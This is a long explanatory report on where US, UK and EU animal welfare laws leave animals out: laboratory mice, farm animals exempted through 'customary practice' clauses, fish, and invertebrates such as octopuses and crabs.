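The lowest of these figures are hard to believe. Carbone points out that a total of 11 million would mean that 16 institutions used half the country's laboratory rodents but only 5 per cent of its covered mammals. But his data can also support a figure far below 111 million. The 16 institutions received about 22 per cent of NIH's research funding, and scaling up by funding instead of by covered mammals gives about 25 million rodents for all NIH-funded institutions. For the total to reach 111 million, companies, government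 laboratories and everyone else would have to use more than three times that number. They might, but Carbone had no data from any of them. The true total is probably above 25 million, and there is little evidence that it is as high as 111 million.

The disagreement is partly about what "use" means. Some of the universities' figures include breeding animals and pups that staff killed for having the wrong genes, which USDA would not count as used. Carbone thinks other institutions undercount. Two of them multiplied their number of cages by about three, the number of mice in a cage on a given day, but in his experience about ten mice pass through a cage in a year.

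No American agency can produce figures on laboratory mice like those available for Europe and Canada. EU law requires member states to report laboratory animals of every vertebrate species, and *Fracture Healing Research* gives the 2017 total as 9 million, including 6 million mice and 1 million rats. Great Britain publishes annual statistics on the number and severity of procedures on mice and other protected animals. In Canada, according to Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?*, about 1 per cent of the mice counted from 2021 to 2024 were in research that caused severe pain, and 62 to 69 per cent were in research that caused moderate to severe distress. The Canadian figures have a gap like the American one, since they omit most private laboratories without government funding.

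### Do excluded animals get less pain relief?

Since USDA doesn't collect pain reports for mice, researchers have looked for evidence in published papers. Carbone and Austin read 400 papers in which scientists had performed major surgery and let the animals wake up. They chose ten kinds of operation, including opening the skull or chest, organ transplants and deliberate nerve injuries. When a paper cited another for its methods, they checked that one too. Among the 338 papers that mentioned anaesthesia or pain relief, 26 per cent of those on rats and mice (68 of 261) reported painkillers after surgery, compared with 40 per cent of those on dogs, primates and pigs (23 of 58).

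This is weak evidence that the exclusion led to worse treatment. Papers on larger animals were also more likely to omit anaesthesia, which Carbone and Austin attribute to editing, since nobody could do these operations on a conscious animal. When all the papers are counted, the figures become 23 per cent for rats and mice and 31 per cent for the larger animals, a difference that could easily be chance. The most useful comparison would be with other rodents, which resemble mice but are covered by the US Act. However, there were only 19 papers on those animals, of which 7 (37 per cent) mentioned painkillers.

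The scientists did not mention painkillers after surgery in 302 of the 400 papers, but in none of those did they say that the animals had gone without. Some scientists surely gave the drugs and didn't think them worth reporting. Carbone and Austin conclude that pain after surgery is probably undertreated, but that the literature isn't detailed enough to be sure.

Other surveys find low rates of reported pain relief for rodents, with some improvement. In *Anesthesia and analgesia for experimental craniotomy in mice and rats*, a review of skull surgery, 12 of 100 studies from 2009 reported painkillers or local anaesthetics, compared with 33 of 103 from 2019. Only one of the later studies reported checking whether the pain relief worked. For rabbits, which the US Act covers, *Reported analgesic administration to rabbits undergoing experimental surgical procedures* (Coulter, Flecknell and colleagues,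 2011) found that the share of papers reporting painkillers rose from 16 per cent in 1995–97 to 50 per cent in 2005–07. Carbone's *Pain in Laboratory Animals* (2011) cites a review of papers from 2006 in which fewer than 5 per cent of mouse papers reported on painkillers or justified doing without them, compared with 27 per cent of primate papers.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of American law. The surveys do not separate American laboratories from those in countries where the law protects mice, and the operations differ between species. People may also find pain harder to recognise in a mouse than in a dog, know less about safe doses, or care less.

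Veterinary clinics have a similar gap in pain relief, which the exclusion of research animals cannot have caused. *Pain Management and Analgesics Used in Small Mammals during Post-Operative Period* cites a study in which vets gave painkillers after surgery to 50 to 70 per cent of dogs and cats but only 21 per cent of rabbits and rodents. The review suggests that vets find it hard to judge small animals' pain and lack information about which drugs are safe for them.

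Official figures show an even larger difference among animals the Act covers. Laboratories must report an animal in "Column E" if it experienced pain or distress and they withheld relief for scientific reasons. In 2024 they put 26 per cent of hamsters and 17 per cent of guinea pigs in that column, but only 1 per cent of dogs. Part of the difference must come from how the animals are used, since a study of an untreated infection belongs in Column E and a study of a dog's diet usually doesn't. But if Congress extended the Act to mice, the law would probably treat them as it treats hamsters, and many would still go without painkillers.

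### Are the other rules enough?

Bailoo and colleagues argue that other regulations already guarantee the welfare of rats and mice in public research institutions. They say that anyone who proposes extending the Act should have to show that the animals would benefit enough to justify the cost. This is a reasonable demand for university mice, which already have a committee, a veterinarian and a rule about pain. The surveys don't show that adding USDA oversight would get them more painkillers. The argument doesn't apply to mice kept by companies, because they aren't in public research institutions.

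Critics reply that this patchwork misses whole organisations. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* describes "entire businesses or colleges flying beneath the radar" because USDA doesn't count their rodents and NIH counts only those in federally funded projects. Coverage under the Act would bring unannounced visits from government veterinarians, investigations of whistleblowers' complaints and public inspection reports. All of these would be new to the company. The main change for the university would be that outsiders inspected its mouse rooms and the public could see what they found.

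NAVS (2025) complains that APHIS inspectors sometimes spend only a few hours a year at a laboratory and rely heavily on what its staff tell them. According to Faunalytics, APHIS has lost more than a third of its inspectors in recent years and has about 77 left for over 17,000 facilities of all kinds. If Congress extended the law to tens of millions more rodents without adding inspectors, hamsters, which are already covered, might get less attention, and mice might get very little.

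The exclusion may also affect which species researchers use. Carbone writes that, in his experience, administrators and scientists know that using more covered animals would bring inspections they would rather avoid, but he could not measure how often this leads anyone to choose a mouse over a hamster. Faunalytics reports that USDA's count of animals fell from around 2 million a year in the 1980s and 1990s to under 1 million a year since 2011. The decline fits his suspicion, but other explanations fit at least as well. Genetic engineering made mice far more useful over the same period, and larger animals cost more to keep.

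NIH could collect some of the missing information without Congress. It could tell institutions whether to count mice or cages, ask how many animals underwent painful procedures, and publish the totals. Carbone recommends this, though it would still leave out the company's mouse. Bailoo and colleagues object that counts don't measure how well laboratories treat their animals, and that numbers can rise for good reasons, such as a pandemic. That is true, but USDA publishes counts for hamsters, and nobody can judge the cost of inspecting mice without knowing roughly how many there are. Some defenders of animal research see counting differently. Kirk Leech, executive director of EARA, a European association that supports animal research, responded to the dispute by saying it was "high time" for an open debate about the numbers of all animals used in American research.

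## How are farm animals exempted from welfare and cruelty laws?

A chicken raised for meat in the United States has less legal protection than a mouse at a federally funded university. Separate federal laws cover the care, transport and slaughter of animals, but in practice none of them protects chickens. State cruelty laws are the main remaining protection, but most exempt standard farming practices. According to *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms*, a survey by the advocacy group Animal Welfare Institute covering events up to 2022, Americans raise and slaughter about nine billion land animals a year for food, 98 per cent of them poultry.

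### From the hatchery to the slaughterhouse

The US Animal Welfare Act does not protect broilers (chickens bred for meat) from the time they hatch, because its food-and-fiber exclusion covers poultry and hatcheries intend the chicks for food. A calf sold to a medical laboratory would come under the Act, but a broiler chick would not, because the exclusion for research birds would then apply.

No federal law sets general standards for how farms house and handle animals. The Animal Welfare Institute lists several failed attempts to pass one. A 1989 bill against crates in which veal calves cannot turn around never reached the full House. A 2008 bill against cruelty to farm animals had six cosponsors and never received a hearing. In January 2017, USDA issued welfare standards for farms that sell organic meat and eggs, but it withdrew them in March 2018, arguing that the organic food law gave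 it no authority over animal welfare and that the costs were too high for the benefits. About 63,000 of the 72,000 people who commented opposed the withdrawal. USDA said in 2021 that it would write a new rule, but organic standards apply only to farms that want the label.

The Twenty-Eight Hour Law limits how long carriers may move animals across state lines before unloading them for at least five hours of food, water and rest, but it excludes poultry, according to the Animal Welfare Institute. In *Beyond the Law*, a lawyer's survey of the rules on farm animals, Wolfson (1995) describes the law as applying to "animals" in general and mentions no clause about birds, so the exclusion probably comes from how officials interpret it. Broiler chickens may not lose much from the exclusion, since farms usually raise them near the slaughter plant and the maximum fine was $500 when Wolfson wrote.

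A few states have their own rules on moving poultry. Pennsylvania did not consider a crate cruel if it held no more than fifteen pounds of live birds per cubic foot, which Wolfson calculates as about four chickens. Connecticut fined people up to $1,000 for breaking its transport law, but only $100 if the animals were poultry.

The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires humane methods to prevent "needless suffering", but only for "livestock". That word could include chickens, as it does in Iowa's cruelty code, but the US Animal Welfare Act refers to "livestock or poultry", as though they were separate groups. USDA, which enforces the slaughter law, interprets "livestock" to exclude poultry. The law also exempts ritual slaughter and, as Wolfson notes, doesn't apply to plants outside the federal inspection system. Twenty-seven states had their own humane slaughter laws in 1995, but four of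 them had not put any official in charge of enforcement.

### How farming customs become the legal standard

Early American cruelty laws mainly protected farm animals. Maine's 1821 statute protected only horses and cattle from beatings, and some legislatures valued dogs so little that they barred owners from claiming compensation when someone harmed their dogs. Dogs are now better protected than farm animals, partly because states have exempted customary farming practices from their cruelty laws.

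Wolfson found such exemptions in 28 states, of which 22 exempted all customary farming practices. Most of the exemptions were recent, since 17 of the states had amended their laws in the previous ten years, four of them (Idaho, Iowa, Michigan and Wyoming) in the previous year. The Animal Welfare Institute counts 37 states as of 2022. Its list omits Nevada, whose exemption Wolfson quotes, so the total may be 38. But the list also includes states whose exemptions were narrow when Wolfson described them. Virginia's covered only the dehorning of cattle, and Ohio's only excused farmers from providing exercise and a change of air.

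The Institute counts six states with no exemption for farm animals in their cruelty statutes: California, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Mississippi, New York and Oklahoma. Minnesota is on the list because its exclusion of farm animals applies to a separate set of welfare rules.

Illinois's cruelty law does not affect "normal good husbandry practices", and Montana's exempts "commonly accepted agricultural and livestock practices on livestock". The Illinois wording might let a court consider whether a practice is good as well as normal, but under Montana's the only test is whether farmers accept it. Idaho's exemption is the broadest of those Wolfson quotes. It covers normal husbandry and any other activity "normally or commonly considered acceptable", and provides that nobody who engages in these activities may "be charged with cruelty to animals".

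These exemptions cover many practices that would hurt any animal. Wolfson's examples of customary practices include castrating pigs without anaesthetic, although someone who did this to a dog could be prosecuted. Other examples are cutting off pigs' tails without anaesthetic, trimming hens' beaks, and starving hens to start a new laying cycle.

Few of the statutes define what is customary, so the answer depends on what most producers do. If enough egg farms adopt a smaller cage, it becomes customary, and the exemption covers it without a hearing or a vote. The earlier a farm adopts the cage, the weaker its legal position. Some states specify how to determine what is customary. Maine and Wisconsin look to practice in the county, and Tennessee looks to a college of agriculture or veterinary medicine. Those colleges are somewhat independent of the industry, though they train the people who work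 in it.

In *Commonwealth v. Barnes*, a 1993 Pennsylvania case, a defendant accused of starving his horses argued that it was a "normal agricultural operation" to stop feeding horses that were going to be sold for meat. Witnesses supported him, and some added that raising veal calves and chickens might also seem cruel if it were not normal in the industry. The court convicted him because he had not shown that the practice was widespread or that he had definitely planned to sell the horses for meat. Wolfson concludes that the defendant's problem was his failure to prove that the practice was common enough.

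Some statutes leave unclear whether custom is an exemption, which prevents a prosecution, or a defence that the farmer has to prove at trial. Wolfson thinks the difference has no practical effect. *Barnes* suggests that it can have one, since the defendant lost for lack of evidence.

Eighty years earlier, an English court had rejected custom as a defence to cruelty. In *Waters v. Braithwaite* (1913), a farmer left a cow unmilked for nineteen hours so that her swollen udder would impress buyers, and he pleaded that this was customary. Justice Darling replied that if the custom existed, "it was time that it ceased".

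### How much do the exemptions change?

Wolfson argues that legislators would not have passed these exemptions unless they believed that ordinary farming broke the cruelty laws. That is possible, but they may only have wanted to spare farmers from prosecutions that would have failed anyway. Such prosecutions were rare. Wolfson searched a legal database for cases of cruelty to farm animals since 1970 and found six nationwide, although such a search misses guilty pleas.

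The states without exemptions are a better test. California and Massachusetts have none, yet farmers there kept hens in cages and sows in crates until voters passed separate laws banning both. Prosecutors could have brought cruelty charges but seldom did, and private groups could not enforce the cruelty laws in their place. When the Animal Legal Defense Fund sued a veal company in Massachusetts in 1986, a federal court objected that the group was trying to enforce a criminal statute that only public prosecutors can enforce. Repealing Idaho's exemption would therefore probably change little on its farms unless prosecutors also became willing to charge farm owners.

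Farm workers in Iowa can lawfully castrate pigs without anaesthetic, but cruelty law still punishes abuse that farmers would not defend. The Animal Welfare Institute describes an undercover investigation at an Iowa pig farm where workers beat pigs with metal rods and stabbed clothespins into their faces. The authorities brought 22 charges, and five of the six workers pleaded guilty.

Some states also reduce the penalty for cruelty to farm animals. Ohio excludes it from felony charges, and Utah reserves felony charges for cruelty to companion animals. Oregon exempts commercial poultry unless there is evidence of gross negligence.

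### Outright exclusions

Iowa exempts customary farming practices and also excludes livestock entirely from its general cruelty law. In 1994 the legislature split its single chapter on injury to animals into one for livestock and one for "Animals Other than Livestock". The definition of livestock includes poultry, so a broiler chicken is not an "animal" under the general cruelty law.

An owner violates the livestock chapter only by treating livestock in a way inconsistent with "customary animal husbandry". The chapter does require owners to provide "sustenance", but it defines this as food, water or a nutritional formula "customarily used in the production of livestock", so what counts as feeding an animal also depends on custom. The Animal Welfare Institute says the penalties are much lighter than those for harming other animals.

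For ordinary farming, it makes little difference whether a state exempts the practice or excludes the animal, since neither kind of law forbids beak trimming. It matters more when someone hurts a chicken for fun. In Montana, that person has abused an "animal" and can't defend the act as a customary farming practice. In Iowa, the livestock chapter applies, and its penalties are lower. When Wolfson wrote, Louisiana and South Carolina excluded poultry from their cruelty statutes, so those statutes might not have applied at all. South Carolina's plants had slaughtered 114.6 million broilers in 1992.

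A separate livestock law is not necessarily weak. Nebraska also moved livestock into its own statute and exempts accepted husbandry practices, but it bars anyone convicted of a felony for neglecting or mistreating livestock from owning any for at least five years.

### New Jersey's attempt to define "humane"

In 1996 New Jersey's legislature told the state's Department of Agriculture to write standards for the "humane" raising, keeping and sale of livestock. The department listed some practices that it presumed to be humane and exempted "routine husbandry practices" in general. It defined these as techniques "commonly taught by veterinary schools, land grant colleges, and agriculture extension agents". (Land-grant colleges are state universities with a mission to teach farming, and extension agents are their advisers to farmers.)

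According to the Animal Welfare Institute's summary of *New Jersey SPCA v. New Jersey Department of Agriculture*, the court struck down the exemption for routine practices as arbitrary and capricious because it defined them too broadly. The court also rejected the rule allowing farmers to dock cattle's tails, because the department had not produced enough evidence that docking was humane.

The court accepted that trimming birds' beaks and castrating mammals could be humane, and objected only to the department's vague conditions for them. The department then rewrote its rules to allow tail docking only when a veterinarian does it for an individual animal. A "knowledgeable individual" may still trim beaks, provided that the work follows the guidelines of United Egg Producers, a trade association. For beak trimming, these guidelines replaced the common teaching of agricultural colleges, which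 the court had rejected as a definition of humane treatment. The guidelines are at least written down, so an inspector can check whether a farm follows them.

The New Jersey ruling doesn't threaten exemptions in most other states. The court could ask whether tail docking was humane because the legislature had made that the test. Idaho's legislature exempted accepted practices directly, so a judge there has no "humane" standard to apply.

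### Do the exemptions deny equal protection?

*Broad Exemptions in Animal-Cruelty Statutes Unconstitutionally Deny Equal Protection of the Law* (Reppy 2007, *Law and Contemporary Problems*) argues that many customary-practice and similar exemptions violate the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires states to give people the equal protection of the laws. Reppy, a law professor at Duke University, claims that North Carolina breaks this rule by exempting farmers, researchers, hunters and vets from its cruelty statute but not other people who work with animals.

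Reppy counts nine exemptions, which depend on what a person is doing. A vet who torments his own dog at home commits a crime, but not if he does it while treating the dog. A chef probably can't be prosecuted for killing a duck cruelly in the kitchen, but can be for kicking a cat that wanders into the dining room. Reppy concludes that each exemption is absolute within its activity and covers even malicious torture.

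North Carolina's exemptions grew slowly. Its first cruelty law, in 1881, exempted only the shooting of game for food. In 1969 the state let private citizens seek court orders against cruelty, and over the next ten years it exempted researchers and then livestock producers from such suits. Reppy suspects that legislators feared groundless suits by animal activists. In 1998, when the state made malicious cruelty a felony, the House wanted exemptions only from the new felony. A conference committee extended them to misdemeanours without explanation, in a budget bill of more than 700 pages. A year later the legislature added exemptions for food production and for raising "aquatic species", although the same act removed fish from the definition of "animal".

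Courts would judge these distinctions by the "rational basis" test, the most lenient in constitutional law. A state passes if any legitimate reason could support the distinction. Reppy argues that North Carolina's exemption for farmers fails even this test, because any reason for exempting them would also justify exempting everyone else who is often around animals.

This argument seems hasty. The state could say that farmers need the exemption because food production, unlike boarding a dog, involves deliberately hurting and killing animals on a large scale. A court could dislike that reason and still accept it as rational.

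Reppy's argument is stronger on the breadth of the exemptions. North Carolina's statute already defines cruelty as causing "unjustifiable pain, suffering, or death", so a farmer with a good reason for castrating a pig had a defence before the exemption existed. The exemption adds protection for causing pain that cannot be justified. The state's best reply is that the exemption spares honest farmers the cost of a trial. Fear of activists' lawsuits may explain the exemptions from private suits, but it is a weak reason for exempting farmers from criminal charges, since a public prosecutor has to decide to bring those.

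Even a successful equal protection claim might not help farm animals. The right to equal protection belongs to people, so the obvious person to bring the claim is a defendant charged with cruelty who wants the same exemption as a farmer. A court could remove the inequality by ending the farmer's exemption or by acquitting the defendant, and an acquittal would leave animals with less protection than before.

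### Farmers' reasons, and the European alternative

Farmers want these exemptions mainly for legal certainty. Cruelty statutes use general words such as "torment" and "unnecessary". A farmer who castrates thousands of piglets a year cannot plan a business if each new county prosecutor may decide that castration is torment. Farmers also argue that rules for dogs don't suit cattle, and that people who understand husbandry should write the standards for it.

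These are good reasons to have detailed rules about farming, but custom is a poor substitute for them. The parties in *Barnes* needed witnesses to establish what was normal, and the New Jersey court found "routine husbandry practices" too broad to be a proper standard. A 1987 British regulation on veal calves gave farmers much more certainty. It required a pen at least as wide as the calf's height at the shoulder, room for the calf to turn around, enough iron to keep it healthy and, after 14 days, daily food with digestible fibre. A farmer could check the first requirement with a tape measure. The regulation also banned the crates in common use. Such bans may be why an industry would prefer to rely on its own customs.

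European law instead judges farming practices by the animals' needs. Wolfson cites the European Convention for the Protection of Animals Kept for Farming Purposes, which requires housing, food, water and care appropriate to each species' "physiological and ethological needs", meaning the needs of its body and its natural behaviour. The EU later gave effect to the convention in its 1998 farm animal directive. Under this test, a practice is not acceptable just because most farmers follow it, so a court or regulator can find that a whole industry fails to meet the standard. In 1979 an appeals court in Frankfurt held that battery cages, then the normal way to keep hens, amounted to cruelty under German law.

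But "appropriate" is also vague. A lower German court rejected another charge of cruelty in 1985, and battery cages remained common in much of Europe for years. Wolfson admits that he could not tell how well governments enforced the European laws he praises. Europe's advantage is probably clearest where legislators have added numerical limits to the general principle. From 1997, the European Community limited journeys in standard vehicles to eight hours for horses, cattle, pigs, sheep and goats, but again not for chickens. American law allowed 28 hours.

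### State confinement laws and the Farm Bill

American campaigners have mostly given up on general cruelty statutes and instead ask states to ban particular practices. Florida's voters restricted crates for pregnant pigs in 2002, and Arizona, California and Massachusetts later passed similar measures by ballot. The Animal Welfare Institute counts another six states that have limited such crates through legislation and seven that have limited conventional cages for laying hens. A specific ban applies even if the practice is customary on other farms.

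Many of these laws affect few animals. Oregon had about 4,000 breeding sows when it restricted crates in 2007. Its law still lets farmers confine a sow for up to 12 hours a day, so an inspector would need to watch for more than 12 hours to prove an offence. Some laws mainly confirm existing practice. Arizona adopted United Egg Producers' guidelines, which allowed as little as 67 square inches per hen, less than the area of a sheet of letter paper. It also barred cities and counties from requiring more space.

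California's Proposition 12, which 63 per cent of voters approved in 2018, has had more influence because it also bans the sale of certain products from closely confined animals, wherever they were raised. Pork producers argued that it interfered with trade between states, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in 2023. The law does not cover broilers. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* quotes its definition of a covered animal as a "calf raised for veal, breeding pig, or egg-laying hen".

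The pork industry has since turned to Congress. In Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Support for Farm Bill 2.0* (2026), the National Pork Producers Council calls for a national solution to housing rules that differ from state to state. The House of Representatives included one in the Farm Bill it passed on 30 April 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026), Section 12006 repeats most of an earlier bill, the Save Our Bacon Act, and would restrict states from enforcing certain livestock standards on products from elsewhere. California could presumably still regulate its own farms, but they would have to compete with cheaper pork from farms that crate their sows.

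The industry's complaint has some merit. A pig farmer in Iowa cannot vote in California, and one who sells in several states may have to meet several standards. A single national standard would solve that problem, but section 12006 doesn't set one. No federal law governs how farmers house pigs, so the provision would remove a state rule without replacing it.

Producers also disagree among themselves. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri pig farmer and former lieutenant governor, says he earns about 5 per cent more for the pigs he sells in California (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*). He opposes the provision because it would remove the reason for the higher price.

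The Senate Agriculture Committee left the provision out of the version it approved on 16 September. Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* welcomed the omission and noted that members of both parties had opposed similar attempts in the previous two Farm Bills. At the end of November, the two chambers still had to agree on a bill. Lawmakers planned to leave for the holidays in less than three weeks, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. The largest obstacle was a dispute about who should pay for food aid, so the fate of California's pork rules may depend on how that dispute is settled.

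### The federal initiative of 2026

The Trump administration has made animal welfare a priority, but mainly for dogs. In February, USDA and three other departments launched a joint enforcement drive that they said would target chronic violators of companion-animal welfare rules and people involved in dogfighting (USDA, 2026). According to Mondaq, the Justice Department's part of the plan also covers zoo animals and animals imported for other uses.

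Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins announced further steps on 21 September. According to the department's statement, reproduced in WTAQ's *USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare* (2026), it will propose stronger standards for dogs in 2027, create an enforcement unit called the Animal Protection Bureau, and review breeders who have given up their licences. Inspectors had already made more than 2,000 visits to dog breeders and brokers that year. The statement mentions horses but includes no new measures for chickens, pigs or cattle on farms. *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals* (Scott-Reid, 2026) reports that the administration's agenda leaves out almost all of the 10 billion land animals that American farmers raise for food each year.

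Much of this follows from the food-and-fiber exclusion, which keeps USDA's animal welfare inspectors off broiler farms. The department has more power inside slaughter plants, where its inspectors work. In the week of the February launch, it proposed letting eligible poultry and pork plants run their lines faster, as Tulsa Today's *USDA Action To Lower Food Costs* (2026) reports. Plants could choose speeds that suited their equipment and food safety record, and inspectors could slow a line if they could not inspect it properly. The announcement discusses food prices, food safety and paperwork but does not mention the birds' welfare.

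## Why were fish and invertebrates left out, and how were some brought in?

The US Animal Welfare Act protects only warm-blooded animals, so it leaves out every fish and invertebrate, including trout in laboratories. British and European laws have mostly protected vertebrates. They cover fish, but they long left out insects and all other invertebrates, including about 750 species of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) and 15,000 species of decapods (crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps). The UK's Animal Welfare Act 2006, for example, excludes lobsters in restaurant tanks because they have no backbone. Since the 1990s a few governments have extended some of their laws to cephalopods and decapods.

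### Warm blood and backbones

When Congress widened the US Act in 1970, it does not appear to have explained why body temperature should decide which animals the Act protects. "Warm-blooded" was probably a convenient term for mammals and birds. Body temperature is a poor guide to whether an animal can feel pain, since frogs have nociceptors (nerve endings that detect damage) as mice do.

The PHS Policy, which covers federally funded research, applies to vertebrates instead, so a committee oversees a university's zebrafish but the USDA does not inspect them. In September, NIH asked institutions whether they could report their animals each year by species and level of pain, much as Carbone had urged (*Request for Information on Feasibility of Annual Reporting of Live Vertebrate Animal Numbers*, 2026). The count would include mice, rats and fish, with estimates for fish if necessary, but not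 octopuses.

The exclusion of invertebrates has a longer history and a better justification. Britain's Cruelty to Animals Act 1876, which required scientists to have a licence for painful experiments on live animals, did not apply to invertebrates. In its explanatory notes to the 2006 Act, the government defended the exclusion on the ground that only vertebrates were then demonstrably sentient.

In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) explain the biology behind this view. All mammals have a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to conscious experience in humans, and birds have a structure with similar connections. Invertebrates and humans have evolved separately for more than 500 million years, and invertebrate brains lack even the basic division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. But different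 structures can perform the same function. Octopuses can see, for example, even though their eyes are organised very differently from those of mammals.

Fish also make it hard to defend the boundary between vertebrates and invertebrates by comparing brains. They have no neocortex or anything close to it, and a few scientists still doubt that they feel pain. The case for protecting fish therefore has to rest partly on how they behave, and there is also strong evidence of this kind for octopuses.

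### Fish that the law covers, but only in general terms

Delaware's cruelty statute excludes fish, crustaceans and molluscs from its definition of "animal", and North Carolina removed fish from its own definition in 1999. Tormenting a goldfish does not break the cruelty statute in either state. In England it could lead to prosecution, because the 2006 Act covers every vertebrate that people keep.

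This coverage protects farmed fish less than farmed mammals. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (2026), an opinion from a body that advises the UK government, compares the definitions in ten British laws. England's 2007 regulations set detailed requirements for farm animals but leave out fish. An English trout farmer must not cause unnecessary suffering and must meet the fish's needs, but those regulations do not specify what that involves.

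EU law has a similar gap. The 1998 farm animal directive includes fish in its definition of "animal" but exempts them from its detailed annex. The 2009 regulation on slaughter contains rules on how to stun pigs and cattle, but for fish it requires only that people spare them avoidable pain, distress and suffering.

A general duty is still better than an exclusion. A British minister can write standards for trout under existing law, whereas Delaware's legislature would first have to change the legal definition of "animal" to include them. But under a general duty, a prosecutor has to show which suffering was avoidable, with no official standard to compare it with.

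Fish also fall outside the UK's Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966, as the veterinary regulator interprets it. People without veterinary training can therefore implant tracking devices in fish, and on some farms they anaesthetise fish every week to look for disease. The Animal Sentience Committee wants to change this, though it accepts that trained fish-farm staff would probably need new exemptions to continue routine work.

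### How the octopus got in

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 replaced the 1876 Act and again covered only vertebrates, but it let the minister add invertebrates without a new statute. The government used this power in 1993 to add one species, the common octopus (*Octopus vulgaris*).

The chairman of the government's advisory committee on animal experiments admitted in 1992 that there was not enough evidence to conclude "with any certainty" that cephalopods could suffer, but he wanted to give the common octopus the benefit of the doubt. British scientists then needed a licence for a painful experiment on a common octopus, but not for the same experiment on a cuttlefish or any other species of octopus.

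In 2005 an expert panel of the European Food Safety Authority assessed invertebrates against seven criteria for sentience that a British working party had published in 1991. The panel recommended protecting cephalopods and decapods in research, and the European Commission included both in its 2008 proposal for a new directive. The EU's 2010 directive covers cephalopods but not decapods. Britain amended its own Act to match, bringing all cephalopods under it at the start of 2013.

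The directive cites scientific evidence that cephalopods can experience pain as the reason for including them, but it does not explain why it leaves out decapods. The evidence on crabs may have seemed more limited in 2010 than it does now, or governments may have been reluctant to license experiments on such a large and commonly used group. The omission is hard to defend on today's evidence. By 2021, Birch and colleagues found "no dramatic difference" between cephalopods and decapods in the quality or volume of the evidence.

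A British laboratory that keeps octopuses may well keep crabs as their food. A scientist who wants to injure an octopus in an experiment needs a personal licence, a project licence and an assessment of whether the likely benefits outweigh the harm. The Animal Sentience Committee points out that injuring a crab in an experiment requires none of these, and that no code of practice covers how crabs are housed or killed.

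### The 2021 review

After Brexit, the British government drafted a bill to recognise animal sentience in law that at first covered only vertebrates. The environment department, Defra, commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence of sentience in cephalopods and decapods. The team drew on more than 300 studies, and two outside experts chosen by Defra peer-reviewed its report.

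Birch and colleagues thought the 1991 criteria were too easy to satisfy in some respects and too narrow in others. One criterion was whether an animal responds to injury in a way that limits the damage. A reflex would meet that test, and people who touch a hot stove pull their hand back before they feel any pain. Another was whether an animal is unwilling to repeat a painful procedure, but the animal may only have become more sensitive after an injury, which happens even in jellyfish. A third was whether an animal has opioid receptors, although invertebrates might control pain with other chemicals.

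The revised list has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics, anti-anxiety drugs or the animal's own body chemicals change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they reduced pain.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with more of a threat when the reward is greater.
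6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending or guarding a wound.
7. It learns to associate harmful events with neutral ones, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics.

The team graded its confidence that each group of animals met each criterion, from "very high" down to "no confidence". It then counted the criteria on which its confidence was high or very high. Seven or more counted as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong", and three or four as "substantial".

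| Group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 (all except 5) | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 (1, 2, 4, 6, 7) | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 (1, 2, 3, 7) | Substantial |
| Anomuran crabs, such as hermit crabs | 3 (1, 2, 6) | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 (1, 2, 4) | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 (1, 2) | Below "substantial" |
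| Caridean shrimps | 2 (1, 2) | Below "substantial" |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 (1) | Below "substantial" |
| Nautiluses | 1 (1) | Below "substantial" |

The low scores mostly reflect a lack of research. The team was never confident that a group failed a criterion. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs for years but have barely looked for sentience in the penaeid family, which includes most farmed shrimps. In the foreword, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton lists caridean shrimps among the groups with substantial evidence, but the review's scores put them just below that grade.

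Adding up the criteria also treats them as equally informative, which they aren't. Clayton notes that an injured animal's preference for painkillers would be convincing by itself, whereas an animal might learn simple associations without feeling anything. The report that set out the criteria makes much the same point about nociceptors. Lobsters and crayfish reach the "substantial" grade by meeting two criteria about anatomy and one about drugs. The drug evidence is striking. A-LAW's *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2024), from a group of British animal lawyers, mentions anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish that changes when they are given human anti-anxiety medicines. Even so, "substantial" sounds stronger than three criteria of this kind can support.

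Birch and colleagues recommended that the law protect all cephalopods and decapods, including shrimps. They argued that laws covering all vertebrates already generalise from a few well-studied species, such as laboratory rats. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts those laws, because rats and trout are also distantly related. But generalising in this way means that the case for protecting farmed shrimps by law rests largely on experiments with crabs.

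The team later published the decapod findings in a journal as *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, with the grades for crabs, lobsters and crayfish unchanged. In *Animal sentience research*, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) replied to other researchers' comments and reported that most broadly supported the method.

### What the Sentience Act does not require

According to LSE's own account, *Animal welfare protection for octopuses*, the review led the government to widen its bill. The UK's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* therefore defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod.

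The Act mainly sets up the Animal Sentience Committee, whose members the Secretary of State appoints. The committee may publish a report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to a policy's possible harm to the welfare of animals as sentient beings. The Secretary of State then has three months, not counting parliamentary breaks, to put a response before Parliament.

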